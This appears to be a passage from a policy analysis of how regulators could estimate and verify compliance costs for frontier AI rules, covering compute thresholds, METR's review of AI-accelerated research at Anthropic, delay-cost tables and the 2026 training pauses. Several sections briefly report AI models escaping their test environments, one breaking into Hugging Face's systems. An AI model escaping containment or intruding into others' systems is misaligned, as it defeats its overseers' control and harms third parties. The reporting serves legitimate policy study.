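The harm from miscounting compute depends on what the threshold triggers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should base the required precautions on tests of those models. Under such a rule, a model wrongly counted as below the threshold would escape a notification and perhaps an evaluation, whereas under a licensing law it would escape the license requirement.

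A developer wants its own model to fall below the threshold, but if it opposes the rule, it also wants the agency to expect many companies above it. At the earlier hypothetical cost of $4.5 million per firm, a rule that covers five firms would cost $22.5 million a year. If an industry group persuades the agency to expect 20 firms, the estimate rises to $90 million, close to the level that triggers a full analysis. The additional firms would also add to the rule's benefits, but probably by less, because their models would be smaller.

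### The dispute over 10^25

The leak of Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 set off a public argument about a compute threshold. Politico published the text on October 16 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded the next day in an X post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?"

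Sacks called the bill "Anthropic-written" and conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his November 30 argument that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers.

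Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer the frontier, and it is a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER text. A well-funded startup could now afford that much compute. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to do 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million at a rent of $2 an hour.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is a much bigger claim. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025), the best-known forecast of how many models such thresholds will cover, predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If each developer had five such models, the lower threshold would cover roughly 20 to 60 companies. That is many more than the five leading labs, but most technology companies don't train large models. The rule would cover them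 only if it counted the original training compute of models they had merely adapted.

Kumar and Manning also found that the number of newly covered models would rise each year, which supports the word "eventually" in Sacks's warning. A threshold that moved to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would take in a steady 14 to 16 models a year. An agency planning to keep a fixed threshold for ten years would have to forecast the growth in covered models, and its cost estimate would depend more on that forecast than on today's count.

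Adding a floor on revenue or spending to the compute threshold could settle much of the dispute. The July FRONTIER text has floors on revenue and development spending that would exempt a startup with one $14 million training run from the main duties. The press accounts of Sacks's criticism describe only the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft. If the draft has no similar floor on revenue or spending, his concern about small developers would be reasonable.

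An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying that it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the company also promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Neither response addresses the threshold. Both sides have interests here, since Anthropic could gain from a rule that weighs more heavily on smaller competitors, and an investor in startups could gain from one that exempts them.

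### Why a developer might want capability to look high or low

A company that sells shares wants investors to believe that its models are very capable. In October, when traders were betting on whether Anthropic would list its shares by the end of the year, a post on 24/7 Wall St. quoted the company as saying that AI could push US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030. When a regulator asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the same company would prefer the answer to be no. If the regulator is estimating what people would lose from a three-month delay, the company again has a reason to describe the model as very capable.

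These descriptions can all be true. A model may be excellent at medical research and useless for making weapons. But many abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

Suppose a rule would delay a model by one month. On a cautious forecast of the model's abilities, users would lose $20 million and the rule would prevent $30 million in expected damage. On an ambitious forecast, both figures are three times as high.

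| Forecast used for usefulness | Forecast used for danger | Loss from delay | Damage prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | $20 million | $30 million | +$10 million |
| Ambitious | Ambitious | $60 million | $90 million | +$30 million |
| Ambitious | Cautious | $60 million | $30 million | −$30 million |
| Cautious | Ambitious | $20 million | $90 million | +$70 million |

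The rule passes on either forecast, as long as the agency uses the same one throughout. An opponent can make it fail by using the ambitious forecast for usefulness and the cautious one for danger, and a supporter can make it look seven times as good by doing the reverse. California's economists made a similar mistake when they used one baseline for costs and another for savings.

### Anthropic's reports on its own acceleration

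The best-documented case of a developer reporting on capability concerns how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than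 "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR had also found problems with an earlier report. In February, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still accepted the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

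Both problems made the models look less capable to readers concerned about safety, which fits the motive. The public wording in August was accurate about the central estimate but omitted the doubt, so it resembles framing that counts as input manipulation. But nothing shows that anyone chose the wording to mislead. Anthropic gave METR the version that contained the doubt, which a company trying to hide it would be unlikely to do, and the missing survey answer looks like a mistake. The two reports also don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors, since METR could find these problems only because Anthropic gave it access.

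### How fast is twice as fast?

METR also made its own estimate after reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees over 11 weeks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

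The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many test scores, and the result changes with the method. Such differences could matter a great deal to an agency that had to set the growth cap in the SAFE AI draft. The last column shows how much longer a company would need to make a year's uncapped progress if the agency held it to its pace before October 2025.

| Method | Pace compared with the earlier period | Added delay |
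|---|---|---|
| Lowest result under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 | 1 month |
| Including models from other labs | 1.4 | 5 months |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 11 months |
| Highest result under other assumptions about task difficulty | 2.9 | 23 months |

Opponents of the cap could cite the highest figure to argue that the delay would be very expensive, while supporters could cite it to argue that the danger is growing quickly. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so either side could choose a number without inventing one.

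Staff impressions are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same factor, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. An agency that used such a poll to estimate the cost of a delay would get a figure several times too high.

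### What Anthropic removed, and why

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

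White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason in a December 4 letter to a British parliamentary committee, and added that the material was commercially very sensitive. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard to verify. She also pointed out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic's motives are therefore less simple than those of a company that opposes every cap.

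The reason is plausible, because details of how a company trains its models would help its competitors, and faster competitors could make the safety problem worse. But nobody outside the company can tell whether a narrower redaction would have protected the same secrets. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for the full report by December 11.

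### What outsiders can estimate

| Figure | Can an outsider estimate it? | Rough error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a leading model's main training run | Yes, if the size of the cluster is known | A factor of about 3 |
| Compute for synthetic data and abandoned branches | Hardly at all | Unknown |
| Length of task a public model can complete | Yes, by testing it | A factor of 2 or more |
| Rate at which public models improve | Yes | Under 10 percent from uncertain human task times |
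| Abilities of unreleased models | Only with the developer's help | Unknown without that help |
| How much AI speeds up a developer's research | Only with the developer's data | Between 1.1 and 2.9 for a central estimate of 1.9 |

The first row comes from a calculation. Suppose outsiders know that a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the training run lasted between 60 and 120 days at 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, it took between 1.6 × 10^26 and 5.2 × 10^26 operations. That range is precise enough to show that the model is above the 10^26 threshold. A range this wide would not help with the model in the earlier example, which a single abandoned branch moved across the threshold.

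Independent testers can measure public models without relying on the developer, though this is becoming more difficult. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of the model, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure.

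The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons' doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but couldn't test for this bias.

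Public models can also give a misleading picture of what a developer has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. With recent internal models included, the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR got the scores for those models from Anthropic and neither requested nor received access to test the models itself.

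## Compliance hours, existing practice and delay: a worked estimate

An agency on a 180-day schedule couldn't check every figure that developers sent it, so it would need to know which ones matter most. It could find out by building a rough estimate and changing one input at a time. The rule and the companies' revenues in this example are hypothetical, so the totals don't predict the cost of any bill in Congress.

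### Staff hours and waiting days

Suppose 15 companies must each file an annual safety report. The five largest must also wait 14 days between finishing safety tests on a new frontier model and releasing it. Each of the five earns $10 billion a year and releases one such model a year.

BIS's 2024 estimate works out at 333 hours per company if 15 companies share it. At $100 an hour, the reports would cost:

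15 × 333 × $100 = about $0.5 million a year

At 1,140 hours, the highest answer Rinehart got when he asked language models about the BIS rule, the cost rises to $1.7 million.

The cost of the wait depends on what happens to the sales. The five developers earn $50 billion a year between them, so 14 days of revenue is $1.9 billion. If customers who can't get the new model never spend that money, the developers lose all of it. But the wait might only push their schedules back. Each developer would start selling its new model 14 days late, replace it 14 days late, and still collect the full $10 billion. It would lose only the value of having the money two weeks sooner:

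$50 billion × 7 percent × 14/365 = $134 million

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the delay costs $58 million. If it postpones only the purchases customers would have made in those 14 days, each by two weeks, and the next model still comes out on its original date, the 7 percent rate applies to $1.9 billion instead of $50 billion, and the cost is about $5 million.

The table starts from a rule that pushes schedules back, with a discount rate of 7 percent, and changes one input per row.

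| Change | Yearly cost of the rule |
|---|---|
| None | $135 million |
| Each report takes 1,140 hours instead of 333 | $136 million |
| 45 companies report instead of 15 | $136 million |
| Staff cost $300 an hour instead of $100 | $136 million |
| The discount rate is 3 percent instead of 7 percent | $58 million |
| The wait is 30 days instead of 14 | $288 million |
| Developers would have waited 11 of the 14 days anyway | $29 million |
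| Customers catch up within two weeks | $6 million |
| Developers lose the sales for good | $1,918 million |

More than tripling the compliance hours raises the total by less than 1 percent. BIS and the trade associations disagreed about hours in 2024, but that difference would hardly matter under a rule that imposed even a short delay. The total changes by a factor of 14 depending on whether developers lose sales or only postpone them.

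That choice also determines whether the rule reaches the $100 million threshold for a full regulatory impact analysis. The reports alone cost far less than that. With the wait included, the rule exceeds the threshold at a 7 percent discount rate but not at 3 percent, and OMB instructs agencies in its manual to use both rates. If developers lose the sales permanently, a one-day wait costs $137 million, which exceeds the threshold by itself. The 14-day total would also exceed $1 billion, the level above which OMB calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty.

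The benefit needed to justify the rule changes just as much. For an accident that would do $1 billion of damage, the rule breaks even at 7 percent if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by about 13 percentage points, and at 3 percent if it lowers it by about 6. At $1.9 billion a year, the rule would cost more than it saved even if it prevented one such accident every year.

A developer that opposed the rule could submit the $1.9 billion figure, and a campaign group could submit the $0.5 million figure for the reports alone, without either of them misstating a number.

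The assumption of one release a year also affects the estimate, but only if delays cause developers to lose sales. If each developer released four models a year and lost 14 days of revenue each time, the loss would be $7.7 billion. If the wait only pushed schedules back, the cost would stay at $134 million, because the same $50 billion would still arrive two weeks late.

### Why lost revenue isn't the cost to society

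A developer can easily document its revenue, but a regulatory impact analysis should measure what society gives up. The next table uses invented shares to convert revenue into an estimate of that social cost.

| Step | Cost of the 14-day wait |
|---|---|
| Revenue of five developers over 14 days | $1,918 million |
| Subtract the four-fifths that their older models would still earn | $384 million |
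| Subtract the half of the rest that passes to rivals | $192 million |
| Subtract the half that would have paid for chips and electricity | $96 million |
| Add what users would have gained beyond the price they paid | $288 million |

The largest step in the estimate comes from counting the revenue that older models still bring in. A customer who can't get the new model this week usually keeps paying for the previous one, so the delay costs the developer only the extra revenue the new model would have earned.

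When sales pass from one US developer to another, the first developer's loss and the second's gain cancel out in a national total. The loss doesn't cancel out if the sales pass to a Chinese developer, because OMB instructs agencies in its manual to focus on effects in the United States.

The last step works in the developers' favor. The table assumes that users value the service at twice its price, so they lose another $192 million that appears in nobody's accounts. Users' losses can be large when a rule removes products. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a working paper which found that the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, drove about a third of the available apps off Google's app store and cut what consumers gained from apps by about a third. A two-week wait would do much less harm, since the product still arrives.

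The result also depends on how much computing capacity the developers have. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had left it short of computing power, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A developer that is already turning customers away could use the same chips to sell more of its older models during the delay, so it would lose less. But it would also find it harder to make up postponed sales afterwards, because its chips would already be busy.

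An agency would need the developers' help with several of these steps. Only they know what a model costs to run, and they have the best data on how many customers switch after a rival's launch. They would have little reason to volunteer either figure, since both would bring the estimated cost of a delay below what revenue alone suggests.

### What developers already do

If the 15 companies already do 80 percent of the work that goes into their reports, the cost of the reports falls from $0.5 million to $0.1 million.

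Existing practice reduces the added cost of a rule more when the rule requires testing and audits. Suppose six companies had to do such work, at the earlier hypothetical cost of $4.5 million each per year. The rule would add $27 million a year if they did none of the work now, and $5.4 million if they already did 80 percent of it. The lower figure assumes that the remaining fifth of the work is no more expensive than the rest. If companies have done the easy parts first, the true cost is higher.

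Public documents suggest the leading developers already do much of what the current bills would require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve companies with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These frameworks describe how a company will test its models for severe risks, secure them, and hold itself accountable. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish them.

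State laws such as California's SB 53 have made some of this mandatory, and the states seem unlikely to relax those laws soon. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state measures called recent misbehavior by AI agents a warning shot.

The newest evidence is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a meeting with President Trump, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it on September 29, 2026, under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. It asks developers for four things:

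- Internal controls that track a model's dangerous capabilities and its alignment, and that stop it from carrying out cyberattacks
- A dedicated team to run those controls
- An outside auditor to verify that they work
- An independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices when they signed. "Several" is too vague to justify a figure of 80 percent. If it meant two of the four, and each cost the same, the figure for existing practice would be 50 percent. Hiring an outside auditor is the practice that matters most under the July FRONTIER text, and the companies' promise to do so is more recent than most of their internal testing.

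The agency would also have to decide whether the practices would last without a rule. The Joint Commitment has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". In a Cato Institute post, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a path toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions open.

The White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is more explicit about what would happen without a rule. In it, companies said they intended to keep their commitments in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company that signed this would find it hard to argue later that it would have dropped the work without a rule. The text isn't binding, but it is the companies' own forecast of the baseline, made before they had a particular cost estimate to influence.

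Existing practice could also remove most of the cost of the 14-day wait. If developers comply with the White House's voluntary reviews of up to 30 days, and would keep doing so, a 14-day wait that ran at the same time would add no further delay. The hypothetical rule would then cost $0.5 million a year instead of $135 million. The agency would have to measure the rule's benefits against the same baseline.

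### Routine in public, expensive in a filing

Developers want customers and voters to think of their testing as routine, but they may want regulators to think of it as expensive. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can routinely spend $4.5 million a year on testing. They conflict only if the company says that a rule requiring the same tests would add $4.5 million to its costs. That could be true only if the company isn't already doing the testing or plans to stop.

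OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, names four outside organizations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. If a rule required these measures, OpenAI's added cost should be small.

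OpenAI has been more careful about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. But the paper calls full safety cases an aspiration, so a rule requiring them would add to OpenAI's costs even by its own public account.

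Safety work also costs more when the law requires it than when a company does it voluntarily. Lawyers have to check the reports, staff have to keep records for inspectors, and managers can't skip a test when a launch is running late. A company could list these as added costs. If the extra work took 1,000 hours a year at $150 an hour, it would cost $150,000, or a thirtieth of the $4.5 million.

No AI developer appears to have made the two conflicting claims in public, so this remains a risk rather than documented misconduct. The closest thing to an accusation is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which praises OpenAI's external testing but urges the company to align its policy positions with its stated safety commitments. The index doesn't mention cost figures. After the White House meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that "there's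 no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." A critic could quote him if Nvidia later warned that a safety rule would slow innovation, but a general remark to the press is weak evidence about the cost of any particular rule.

Public statements can also exaggerate how much a company does, which would make an official cost estimate too low. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment, despite controls meant to keep them off the web, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. According to Duball, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach. If an agency credited the six signers with 80 percent of the required work when they really did 50 percent, it would estimate $5.4 million for a rule that cost $13.5 million.

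### What the pauses of 2026 show about delay

Developers chose to slow down several times in 2026, which should be better evidence about the cost of delay than an invented revenue figure.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face breach, and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company paused again in September after an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier,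 Part 2* that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

| Decision | What stopped | What the company disclosed about cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | New monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers |
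| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Apparently nothing |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Apparently nothing |

The one figure in the table is the cost of a safeguard that OpenAI introduced at about the same time as a pause, not the cost of the pause itself. OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the safeguard, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). An agency could easily misuse the figure, as the Center for Data Innovation did with the 17 percent overhead in the EU study. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and the monitoring covers the riskiest 5 percent, the overhead is $100 million, but applying 20 percent to the whole budget would give $2 billion. To use the figure, an agency also needs to know what share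 of computing the monitoring covers.

Even the smaller amount is far more than the hypothetical reports cost. A rule that required such monitoring could be expensive even if it took few staff hours and caused no delay. It would add little to costs at OpenAI, which already does the monitoring, but might add a lot for a competitor that doesn't.

Under the earlier method, with the same invented revenue of $10 billion, Anthropic's six-week delay would cost $1.15 billion in lost sales, or $81 million if the whole schedule moves back. Both figures assume that starting the run six weeks late means releasing six weeks late, which may be wrong. Anthropic said its smaller-scale research would continue, so it may use the time to make the eventual run better or shorter. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the decision would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three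 days. OpenAI's August pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long either, as the company had released it by September 11.

A company that pauses voluntarily presumably expects to gain more than it loses. The pauses therefore suggest that a leading developer can bear a delay of two to six weeks, at least when it chooses the timing. They are weaker evidence about a compulsory wait, because that would apply to every release, including those where the company saw no danger and had a product launch planned.

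A compulsory wait could cost each company less than pausing alone in one respect. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down, so OpenAI risked losing ground to a competitor. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reported. A rule that made all five developers wait would reduce that risk. It wouldn't reduce the cost to society in the same way, because ground that one US developer loses to another isn't a loss to society.

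### If AI does the compliance work

All the estimates so far use today's staff hours. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, argue that this will make forecasts too high. They expect AI systems to do a growing share of compliance work cheaply, including running safety tests, watching for incidents, filing reports and corresponding with regulators. Their precedent is the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, where falling prices for renewable energy made compliance much cheaper than expected.

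The argument could make a large proportional difference to the cost of the reports. At $0.5 million a year, they cost $5 million over ten years before discounting. If AI cut the hours by 30 percent every year, the ten-year total would be $1.6 million, and a forecast based on today's hours would be about three times that.

Cutting the compliance hours by 90 percent saves only $450,000 of the rule's $135 million cost. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that automation cannot shorten a waiting period, such as six months during which a developer may not distribute its most advanced model. They also exclude physical security and tests that need human participants.

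A rule built on testing and audits falls in between. Of the $27 million for six companies, $9 million pays for staff time and $18 million for outside auditors. A 90 percent cut in staff hours would save $8.1 million, or 30 percent of the total. Auditors could use AI as well, but they would pass the savings on only if they had to compete for clients.

It is uncertain how soon any of this will happen. METR's time horizon of at least 16 hours for one recent model makes the forecast plausible for tasks such as running automated tests. But METR measures mostly software tasks, and a model completes tasks of that length only half the time. A company that could be fined for a false report would want a person to check each one. It would also be hard to trust a model's safety report on itself or its successor, particularly after a year in which models broke out of their test environments.

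As O'Keefe and Frazier say, the forecast also holds only if the rule stays the same. If reports become cheap, an agency may ask for more of them. AI would also reduce the cost of testing that companies already do voluntarily. That testing isn't a cost of the rule, so an agency shouldn't count the saving as a reduction in compliance cost.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger," under which a rule takes effect only when an automated tool can do the required work below a set price. In their example, the tool has to identify dangerous models with error rates of no more than 1 percent and cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation. This caps the cost for every company, including small ones. They concede that the rule could take effect too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tool does, and that the savings would be hard to measure.

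A trigger would give developers another figure to influence. They will know before anyone else how much of their compliance work AI can do, and a developer that opposed the rule could delay it by keeping quiet about its own tools or by disputing the accuracy of other companies' tools. Companies that sell compliance software would have the opposite motive, since the rule would create their market. They might claim that a tool was ready before it was.

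## Ways to check figures supplied by developers

If a developer doesn't disclose a cheap compliance tool, an agency may be able to order the developer to hand over its records. The EPA does this for water pollution rules. In 2010, it sent more than 700 power plants a compulsory questionnaire about their equipment and finances before tightening its limits on them, but it didn't issue the final rule until 2015.

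### Demanding the records

The Commerce Department has broad powers of this kind. BIS noted in its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register that the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports by regulation or subpoena, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Because these powers exist to support national defense, a developer could challenge their use to estimate the cost of a purely civilian safety rule.

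It is a federal crime to knowingly give an agency a false answer on a matter that affects its decision. The threat of prosecution works best for questions about the past, because it is hard to prove that a forecast was a lie. How the agency words its survey questions determines which other kinds of manipulation it can detect.

| Weak question | Better question | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours would the rule take? | How many hours did your staff record on similar work in each of the last three years? | False numbers and unusual years |
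| What would an audit cost? | What did you pay for past audits, and what did they save you? | Selective inclusion |
| What would the rule add to your costs? | Which of these tests do you already run, and which are in next year's budget? | A chosen baseline |
| Do you have a cost estimate? | Please send every estimate that anyone in the company prepared. | Silence, and sending only the highest estimate |

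These questions don't help if a company has avoided measuring its costs, but an employee might still know that the work is easy. In its comment on the BIS rule, IAPS suggested letting company staff and third parties report to the bureau voluntarily. It intended this for safety information, and an engineer would probably be less willing to take risks to expose an inflated timesheet than to expose a dangerous model.

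Agencies have compelled answers from AI developers before. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about their AI partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The July FRONTIER text allows 180 days for the first rules, about half that time.

Companies answer more fully if an agency promises to keep their figures secret, but then rivals and critics can't challenge those figures. Even a promise of secrecy may not persuade companies to cooperate. In the 1970s the FTC ordered about 450 large manufacturers to report their costs and profits for each line of business. It planned to publish only industry totals, but many of the companies still fought the order in court for years.

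The Commerce Department checks costs reported by companies in antidumping cases, where it decides whether foreign companies are selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. Its officials visit the companies and trace the reported costs back to their ledgers. Lawyers for the other side can see the confidential figures under a protective order that bars them from sharing them with their clients. Byrne similarly asked Anthropic to show his parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report in confidence.

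If a company in an antidumping case doesn't cooperate, the US Commerce Department can replace the missing information with assumptions unfavorable to the company. For a frontier AI rule, an agency could assume that a developer that withheld figures could comply cheaply, which would remove most of the incentive to withhold them. But such assumptions can also distort the result. The economist Bruce Blonigen found in 2006 that discretionary practices, including this one, explained much of the rise in US antidumping duties between 1980 and 2000. An agency that wanted a rule could misuse the same power to produce a low cost estimate.

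### What a company tells its investors

An agency can also compare a developer's cost figures with what the developer tells investors. A company that wants a regulator to think a rule would be ruinous usually wants to reassure shareholders that it could manage. Since 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to describe any material effects that complying with regulation has on their spending, earnings and competitive position. Investors can sue over false statements in a company's filing to go public, where the special legal protection for forecasts doesn't apply.

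Checking developers' figures against their public filings works best for large amounts. The July FRONTIER text sorts developers by revenue and development spending, and a company going public has to publish audited accounts that show its revenue and total research spending. An agency could use the same accounts to check the revenue figure in an estimate of delay cost. But a $4.5 million compliance bill at a company with $10 billion in revenue is far too small to appear in a filing. Google and Meta report results for much larger businesses, which makes AI compliance costs even harder to find.

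Anthropic's 2026 filing covers the harm its models might do as well as its finances. Duball reported in September that the company's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm. If Anthropic told a regulator that a safety rule would prevent almost no harm, the agency could cite those warnings in response. There is no sign that Anthropic has made such a claim. Lawyers also list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors sue over omitted risks. A company might therefore warn both investors and regulators that regulation could be costly, and the consistency would be only weak evidence that the warning was accurate.

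Statements that seem to conflict may also concern different things. In August Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In an amended filing on November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. An agency would have to check that two statements cover the same dates, definitions and models before accusing a company of contradicting itself.

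Systematic comparisons of what firms tell regulators with what they tell investors are hard to find, but there are individual examples. In 2016 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the SEC that several financial companies had called a proposed rule on retirement advice unworkable in their comments to the Labor Department, while telling investors that they could adapt to it. She opposed the companies and chose the quotations, so her examples don't show how common the practice was.

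There is better evidence that firms adjust their accounts when officials are examining them. In a 1991 study, the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones looked at 23 US companies that stood to gain from import restrictions, which the government was more likely to impose if the companies seemed to be struggling. She found that they had used accounting choices to lower their reported profits in the year of the government's investigation. Steven Cahan found a similar pattern in 1992 among firms under antitrust investigation. Both researchers had to estimate how much of the change in profit came from accounting choices. But if their estimates were right, figures for investors aren't an independent check, because companies know that regulators read them too.

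### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have had more access to frontier developers than most regulators have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI announced more limited arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements, drawn from company and evaluator statements and press reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the evaluators' own conditions.

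| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Several people for six weeks |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | Models in training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety documents |
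| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether they think a redaction was justified | The conditions and limits of their work | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected their conclusions |

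Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

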